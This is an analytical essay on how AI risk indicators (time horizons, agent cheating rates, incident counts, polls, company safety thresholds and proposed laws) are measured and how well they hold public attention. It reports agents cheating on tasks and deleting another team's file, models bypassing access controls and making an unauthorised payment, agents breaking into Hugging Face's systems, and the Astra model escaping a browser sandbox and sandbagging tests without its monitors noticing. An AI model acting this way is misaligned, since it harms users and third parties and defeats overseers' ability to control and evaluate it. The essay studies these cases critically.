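The term "time horizon" is easy to misunderstand. A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

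*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. It put the best model's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months.

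If d is the doubling time in months, a series grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months. The table shows what readers would see if a series began at one hour and kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Year | Time horizon | In 40-hour weeks | Compared with last year | Increase | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
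| 0 | 1 hour | 0.025 | – | – | 0 cm |
| 1 | 10 hours | 0.25 | 10 times | 9 hours | 1 cm |
| 2 | 100 hours | 2.5 | 10 times | 90 hours | 2 cm |
| 3 | 1,000 hours | 25 | 10 times | 900 hours | 3 cm |

Every annual report could carry the same headline, "ten times last year's figure", and the figures would form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Readers who judge each figure by its ratio to the last would never see anything unusual, as with any exponential series. Readers who think in working time would see the yearly increase grow from about a day's work in the first year to more than five months' work in the third.

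The real series has not grown this steadily. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, so the line has become steeper even on a logarithmic axis. Because that acceleration was itself news, interest in the chart so far is little evidence of how people would respond to a trend that merely continued.

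### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Tracking a risk number over a long period requires a consistent test, but AI models keep becoming too capable for the tests used to measure them. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and testing GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have required significant changes to the software.

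The new set lasted a few months. In March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described it as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, a gap of more than a year's progress at the current pace. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but these are hard to calibrate. If two specialists each attempted 50 tasks that take 32 hours, the work would take 3,200 hours.

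Tests scored in percentages become outdated even sooner. Models have saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, already has a refined version. When a harder test replaces an old one, the published score drops even though the models have improved. A reader who checks the scores once a year might mistake the drop for a decline in ability.

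Time horizons avoid that drop because the unit stays the same when the tasks change. But rises of the same size aren't necessarily equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which one more unit always means the same amount.

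The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace. A publisher could therefore be fairly confident that time horizons were doubling every few months but unsure whether today's was 12 hours or 60.

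### Why capability is not harm

A model that can finish a week-long software task could fix security holes or exploit them, so a longer time horizon shows only that more is possible. It may also overstate what models can do outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from AI companies for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a stronger criticism of people who extend the trend to real research work than of METR, which deliberately uses tasks that are self-contained and easy to score.

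Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models' judgement seems to lag behind these skills. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

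AI companies often control the more direct evidence of danger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. A public series built on such access would depend on what the company allowed METR to publish each time.

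### Rates of cheating

Unlike time horizons, misbehaviour rates can fall, and they are more closely related to harm. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

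Three models that Gray Swan reported on within a week in November scored 0.8%, 8.0% and 18.6%. With a range that wide, a chart of the trend would look reassuring if it followed the best model and alarming if it followed the worst. An average would change whenever a company released several small models at once.

The measured cheating rate also depends on how hard the testers look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares two earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark with a new audit of 22 models. The earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful runs, while the new one found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The audits covered different models, but the gap is so large that it probably also reflects how thoroughly they checked. In the new study, strict instructions not to cheat cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. A publisher who changed the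 instructions between updates could report a large improvement without any change in the models.

Harm can also grow while the rate falls. If agents cheat on 10% of a million tasks, they cheat on 100,000 tasks. If the rate then falls to 1% while use grows to 20 million tasks, they cheat on 200,000.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, relies heavily on news reports. Its count can therefore rise because people use AI more or because journalists become more interested in such stories. If editors lost interest, the count might fall while the accidents continued, so the count is a poor tool for detecting fatigue.

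Company disclosures depend on when the company finds and publishes incidents, rather than on editors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. Most of the 19 happened in May or June, but OpenAI took months to find or publish them. A chart by date of disclosure would therefore show incidents increasing in the autumn, while a chart by date of occurrence would show a peak in early summer.

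OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation, which should uncover more cases. It has also blocked models from the live internet during those stages, which should prevent some. The number of published cases could therefore rise or fall regardless of how the danger changes. A company that looks harder for cases and publishes more of them will also seem worse than one that keeps quiet.

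### Expert probabilities and another clock

Surveys of AI researchers come closest to measuring how dangerous experts think AI is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and each time the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. That number is frightening, but because it hasn't changed, editors have nothing new to report. The stability is also hard to interpret, because the surveys reached different people and there is no record of past human extinctions to check the estimate against.

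The business school IMD runs an AI Safety Clock, modelled on the Doomsday Clock, to show how close the world is to dangerous AI beyond human control. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight, according to Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*. A year later, in September 2025, it stood at 20 minutes, after a four-minute change that IMD (2025) called its largest single adjustment. IMD moved it to 18 minutes in March 2026 (IMD, 2026).

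At the average pace of those 18 months, IMD's clock would reach midnight about two and a half years after the March setting, so it is approaching midnight much faster than the Doomsday Clock. The latest move was half the size of the one before, although METR's time horizons were growing faster than ever in those months. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* bases the setting on the sophistication, autonomy and "execution" of AI systems, so the setting also depends largely on capability.

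### What the polls show

Polls that repeat the same question are the best available test of whether the public is losing interest or concern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
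| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The national figure jumped in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and has since stayed within two points. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 points for 2026, so the small changes may be noise. Over the last of those years, METR's longest time horizons grew several-fold. This could be read as indicator fatigue, since the danger seems to be growing while concern stays about the same.

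The results by age make that reading less plausible. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, changes that almost cancel out in the total. If repetition were dulling people's concern, we would not expect younger adults, who have presumably seen plenty of news about AI, to become more worried. The decline among those aged 50 to 64 fits habituation better, but it could also be because they tried AI and found it useful. The share of this group expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, so they haven't come to think it harmless. Among all adults, that share rose from 64% to 71%.

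Opposite changes among Republicans and Democrats also cancelled out for a time. The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, while Democrats' concern grew, until the two parties were almost level.

Pew's question is a limited test of fatigue. Slightly uneasy and terrified people can both answer "more concerned than excited", so the figure could stay flat while feelings became stronger or weaker. The question is also about AI in daily life, which makes people think of chatbots and jobs before catastrophe. People also can't tire of indicators they have never seen, and most Americans have probably never come across time horizons or cheating rates, which Pew did not ask about. One-off polls are even less useful for tracking trends. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found a mix of concern and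 excitement across 37 countries, which will be more useful once a second survey allows a comparison.

### The reception of repeated bad news

Among people who follow AI closely, interest in the time-horizon chart seems to have grown as its figures rose. Transformer's critique, *Against the METR graph*, complains of how often researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost it. The chart reached general news in February 2026. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), on the website of the British radio station Coast FM, said the mood had gone from feverish to panicked after the latest results. By April, Lee (2026) was discussing the chart's possible demise in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. This coverage suggests that the chart is still holding attention, though mostly among people with a professional interest in the subject.

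Stories about misbehaving models are a better test, because they reached the public in quick succession. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a British government test had cheated. In August, the headline on Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described agents going "rogue" again. OpenAI published six cases on 16 September, which were covered in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* and ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). Four more followed in October.

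Words like "more" and "again" show that journalists were treating the incidents as a running story, but not that they were losing interest, since follow-ups can be newsworthy too. The September batch was also newsworthy for other reasons. It was the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI also used it to warn that the industry could not responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. If the October batch received less coverage, the lack of a new policy or a similar warning might explain the drop as well as fatigue would. A proper comparison would count the articles and searches that followed each batch and adjust for how serious the cases were.

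Good news can revive interest too. The low cheating rates that Gray Swan reported for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models prompted Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The question in its summary is whether this is the end of such cheating. An indicator that sometimes improves may therefore hold journalists' attention better than one that only gets worse.

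AI was also a prominent issue in the November 2026 US midterm elections, which suggests that the public still cares about it. But voters could be worried about their jobs without having noticed any risk indicator. Overall, public concern seems to have levelled off at a high point in 2023 and then shifted between groups. The evidence gives little support to the idea that people have grown tired of AI risk numbers, perhaps because they have seen few of them.

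### Were the earlier warnings false alarms?

Some critics think the public has good reason to stop listening, because earlier warnings about AI came to nothing. They often cite GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but didn't release in full because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now seems weak, and the caution looks to many people like publicity. Critics make a similar complaint about the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, since the companies didn't pause and no catastrophe followed.

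Defenders reply that these were precautions, not predictions. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong, and the open letter gave no date for a disaster. They add that OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading, since later models do write convincing text on demand.

The critics have the better case on GPT-2. Delaying the release can't explain why so little harm followed, because OpenAI released the full model after nine months and there was still no wave of abuse. Later models don't justify the warning, since it was about GPT-2 specifically. The agents that broke rules in 2026 don't justify it either, because they are evidence of a different danger.

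A poor record of warnings about weak models doesn't mean people should discount today's warnings at the same rate. Any alarm is right more often when the danger is more common, so if stronger models are more often dangerous, warnings about them will be more reliable than earlier ones were. However, this argument can be abused, because it would excuse any number of past mistakes.

Dated forecasts are easier to judge, and they have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra's middle estimate for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March that seemed much too low, but November's figure, measured on a new set of tasks, was close to it at up to 27 hours. By contrast, Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, implied task lengths more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. But these forecasts are about capability, and a forecaster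 who predicts time horizons well may still be wrong about harm.

It is unclear whether the false-alarm charge has reduced trust in AI warnings much. Most people have probably never heard of GPT-2's staged release, and residents of tornado-prone areas had only a vague idea of how often tornado warnings there were wrong. Distrust seems more likely among journalists and officials, who remember the earlier warnings and help decide whether the public hears the next one.

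## How an AI risk indicator could stay noticed

Publishers can't make a smooth rise jump, but they can choose what the public sees of it. Suppose an invented indicator gives the length of task, in skilled-human hours, that the best AI models can complete unaided. It doubles every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported for time horizons in November 2026:

figure = 2^(t/3.6) hours

Here t is the number of months since a fixed starting date, when the figure was one hour. The table shows the second year under five designs.

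| Design | January | April | July | October | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figure | 10 hours | 18 hours | 32 hours | 57 hours | 102 hours |
| Change since the fixed date | 10 times | 18 times | 32 times | 57 times | 102 times |
| Tasks AI can now do unaided | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Result compared with forecast | Equal | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 3.1 times |
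| Level tied to an action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The shortest task on the list takes a person 5 hours, and each of the others takes twice as long as the one before. In their January forecast, the forecasters assumed a doubling every seven months, the pace METR found in 2025. When the figure reaches 40 hours, the level rises to 2 and developers must hold back their newest models until outside testers have examined them.

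### What each design gains and loses

The raw figure is the most accurate of the five but holds attention least well. It rises by 8 hours in the first quarter and 45 in the last, but readers who judge by ratio see the same 78% rise each quarter. Adding the doubling time would help people estimate its future values.

Reporting change since a fixed date gives the same numbers here, because the series started at one hour, but the fixed starting point counters people's tendency to shift their reference level as the numbers rise. But after another year, the figure would be about 1,000 times the original, and people have little feel for numbers that large. The choice of date also matters, because starting a year earlier would make every multiple ten times as big.

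The yes-or-no list replaces an abstract number with things people can picture, as the chart of the frozen lake did, and gives editors an event to report. But the choice of tasks determines whether progress looks steady or accelerating, even when the list is accurate. This list gains a task every 3.6 months, which looks like steady progress. If the tasks took 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 hours instead, models would complete the last four after about 6, 8, 10 and 11 months, which would look like runaway acceleration. The list of eight also runs out in less than two years, and it doesn't show the many tasks at which a model succeeds only sometimes.

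Temperature records become less newsworthy as they stop surprising people, and comparing each new result with a forecast addresses that problem. In the example, the result looks more remarkable every quarter. But the gap between the result and the forecast measures the forecasters' error rather than the danger. If they had assumed the correct pace, the gap would have stayed at zero while the figure grew tenfold. If they had expected a doubling every three months, the result would have been 37% below the forecast by the end of the year, and some journalists would probably have reported that AI was slowing down. The publisher could also create alarm by setting the forecast too low, so somebody else should make it.

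The level changes once, in early August. Because an action follows the change, people should distrust it less than they did the American terrorism colours. However, the public sees no change for seven months, while the figure quadruples. Raising the level also costs developers money, so they will press officials to wait, which is the opposite of the pressure under the colour scale.

The level is probably the most robust choice, with the raw figure and its doubling time printed underneath. Adding a forecast would help show when the trend has changed.

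### A rule that needs attention once

Four of the five designs depend on people reacting repeatedly, which they do badly. A trigger, which is a threshold with an action attached, avoids this problem. It works like a fuse, which an electrician chooses once and which then cuts the current whether or not anyone is worried about fire.

In Downs's issue-attention cycle, public alarm is brief, but the laws and agencies created during it keep working after people lose interest. A trigger agreed on during that alarm could therefore protect people years later, even if they no longer reacted to the figures at all.

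Somebody still has to measure the danger and decide whether it has crossed the threshold. If the invented series were as uncertain as METR's, which could be off by a factor of 2.3, the true value might pass 40 hours at any time from late March to mid-December. A rule should therefore specify which estimate counts. A rule to act as soon as testers can't rule out a crossing would take effect in March, but it would also cause some false alarms.

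A trigger also needs protection from the people it restrains, who have the most reason to change it just before it takes effect. Protecting it at that point may require people to pay attention again.

### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies have written many triggers of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks and require new safeguards.

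Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as of May 2025, the company could release a model that had passed the relevant threshold only after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checking that the model didn't need stronger ones.

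OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to having adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, the commitment also covers development.

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" as triggers. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some areas, according to an updated post (Google DeepMind, 2025). ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that the company "aims to" inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that safeguards haven't dealt with, which is weaker than a promise. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, notes that the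 April revision was the only one without a press release. People need to pay attention to a trigger mainly when it is being written, so revising it quietly loses much of the benefit.

### What happened when models reached them

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. They were aimed mainly at people with modest resources who might seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and included programs that block dangerous content. In its review of the policy behind these safeguards, Anthropic (2026) says its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them.

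In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI announced its preparations. In July, ChatGPT agent became the first model it treated as High in biology. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

The most serious crossing came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

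OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a web browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, only 27 days after the first announcement, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

That seems quick for the highest level in the framework, but OpenAI had never promised to withhold a Critical model. It had promised safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it also judged whether they did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had noted that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. If the action tied to a trigger is vague, most of the decision still has to be made after the trigger is reached.

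The threshold still seems to have changed what OpenAI did, though its effect is hard to separate from that of an accident earlier in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the accident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. The company paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

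### How much notice the crossings drew

Nobody seems to have counted the news stories that followed each crossing, so it is hard to compare how much coverage each one got. The Critical rating made headlines, at least in the specialist press. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) led with the rating and called it a significant escalation.

The rating seems to have mattered less in Washington. On 16 September, two weeks after it was issued, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They cited whistleblowers and that summer's incidents, but didn't mention that a model had reached OpenAI's highest threshold. One letter is weak evidence, but the groups had good reason to include anything that might persuade senators.

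Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. By February 2026 it had concluded that this mostly hadn't happened, partly because its uncertainty about the risk weakened the public case. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

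In the same review, Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards. A company's praise for its own rule deserves some suspicion, but the contrast with the failure Anthropic admits suggests that the thresholds worked better as triggers inside the company than as signals to everyone else.

### How the rules changed

Anthropic has revised its policy often. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a revision on 14 May 2025, the same month the company activated ASL-3. The timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic weakened the policy to suit a model.

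The February 2026 revision went much further. Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also set out its future plans as public goals that it would grade itself on, rather than as hard commitments. It argued that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. By 8 July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

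GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments that the company won't follow. That is a fair defence of Anthropic, but the main weakness of voluntary triggers is that a company can rewrite them before its models reach the levels at which obeying would be hardest, as Anthropic did.

OpenAI also plans to change its framework, after finding that it needed safeguards the framework didn't cover. Changes like this can make a rule stricter. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, an expense it would be unlikely to accept if it only wanted to relax its rules.

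### Proposals to give triggers legal force

A law would make it harder for a company to change a trigger that has become inconvenient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes legislation with five elements. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), one would block companies from training or releasing models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept up, and another would require a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

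The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic is adopting 14 days for now. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The invented series grows by about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 and 77% in 90. These figures show only how short two weeks is at the current pace, because a wait wouldn't stop all progress. Amodei argues that even a short wait gives researchers time to study a model before it contributes to its successor.

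Three bills before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow a federal agency to limit how fast capabilities grow.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
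- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent testing organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the invented series doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. If legislators set a threshold at ten times today's figure, AI could pass it before anyone had the power to enforce it. The draft's emergency powers to halt a model, however, would apply almost immediately.

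Other proposals are less definite. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI call for "evolving limits" on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest ways to control when companies develop AI above a specified capability level. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and warns that politicians will adopt a flawed version unless somebody works out a better one first.

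Legal triggers also need enough staff to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing an earlier blueprint, argues that a testing requirement works only if the federal testing agency can keep up with every new model. If it can't, companies may face long delays, or the agency may approve models it has hardly examined.

### Which ideas have a record in AI

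Most of the advice in this section comes from other fields. Only the approach in the last row of the table has been used much in AI, but nobody has compared companies that had triggers with similar companies that didn't.

| Recommendation | Where the evidence comes from | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Report the doubling time | Swiss students' estimates of an epidemic | METR does this, but its effect on attention is untested |
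| Keep the starting date fixed | Tweets about unusual weather | Untested |
| List tasks as yes or no | Charts of a freezing lake | Untested |
| Publish a forecast first | Reasoning from news values | Forecasts exist, but their effect on attention is untested |
| Let warnings expire | The design of American terrorism alerts | Untested for public warnings |
| Attach an action to a threshold | Company safety frameworks | Companies have done this since 2023 |

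### Objections and replies

Some critics expect companies to game any number that matters. If a high score on a dangerous skill delays a release, a company gains by choosing tests likely to give low scores or by not trying hard to bring out the model's full ability. The model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, although researchers were pushing it to evade the monitors.

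The usual remedy for misleading test results is to have outsiders run fresh tests. OpenAI created a fresh test itself after Astra got a perfect score on a public hacking benchmark. It worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Companies also want to impress customers, so hiding a model's ability from everyone would hurt their sales. Fresh tests and this commercial incentive work better against a company that cheats than against a model that recognises when it is being tested. To catch such a model, evaluators inside the company would have to compare its test results with what it does in everyday work.

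Thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, but people can still plan around them, as drivers do with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because there is so little past data, so some thresholds may be badly chosen. Officials can correct these later, and LawAI recommends that legislators name a capable body to keep such rules up to date.

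A regulator that can update the rule can also loosen it. One remedy would be to let the regulator tighten a threshold immediately but make it wait six months before relaxing one. Six months is longer than the current doubling time, so a company could not easily get the rule changed for a model it was about to release.

A more troubling objection is that a publisher who chooses a design because it alarms people may mislead them. The five rows of the first table describe the same growth, but one shows a figure that has tripled against expectations and another shows nothing until August. Readers who learned that a publisher had picked the scariest row might trust its next warning less.

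No display is perfectly neutral, so publishers have to choose one. They can announce the design before they know the results, keep it for several years and print the raw series beside it. Including a measure that can improve, such as the rate at which models cheat, would also make the publisher more believable. These steps only partly answer the objection, because many people will see a headline and never look at the raw series.

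Public attention may not be enough to overcome the other obstacles to changing policy. In mid-September 2026, Solender (2026) described two senators from opposing parties pressing for a vote on their AI bill in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Two days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states enacted modest rules close to what companies already did, while the most demanding bills failed.

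Attention may still have helped. Hashim and colleagues point out that vague calls to do something about AI turned into detailed bills within a few months. Those months included several accidents and an election, so it would be hard to show that any published indicator contributed. An indicator could be more useful to the few officials and legislative staff who write the rules. They need the number to be accurate enough to use as a trigger in a rule, even if they don't find it frightening.
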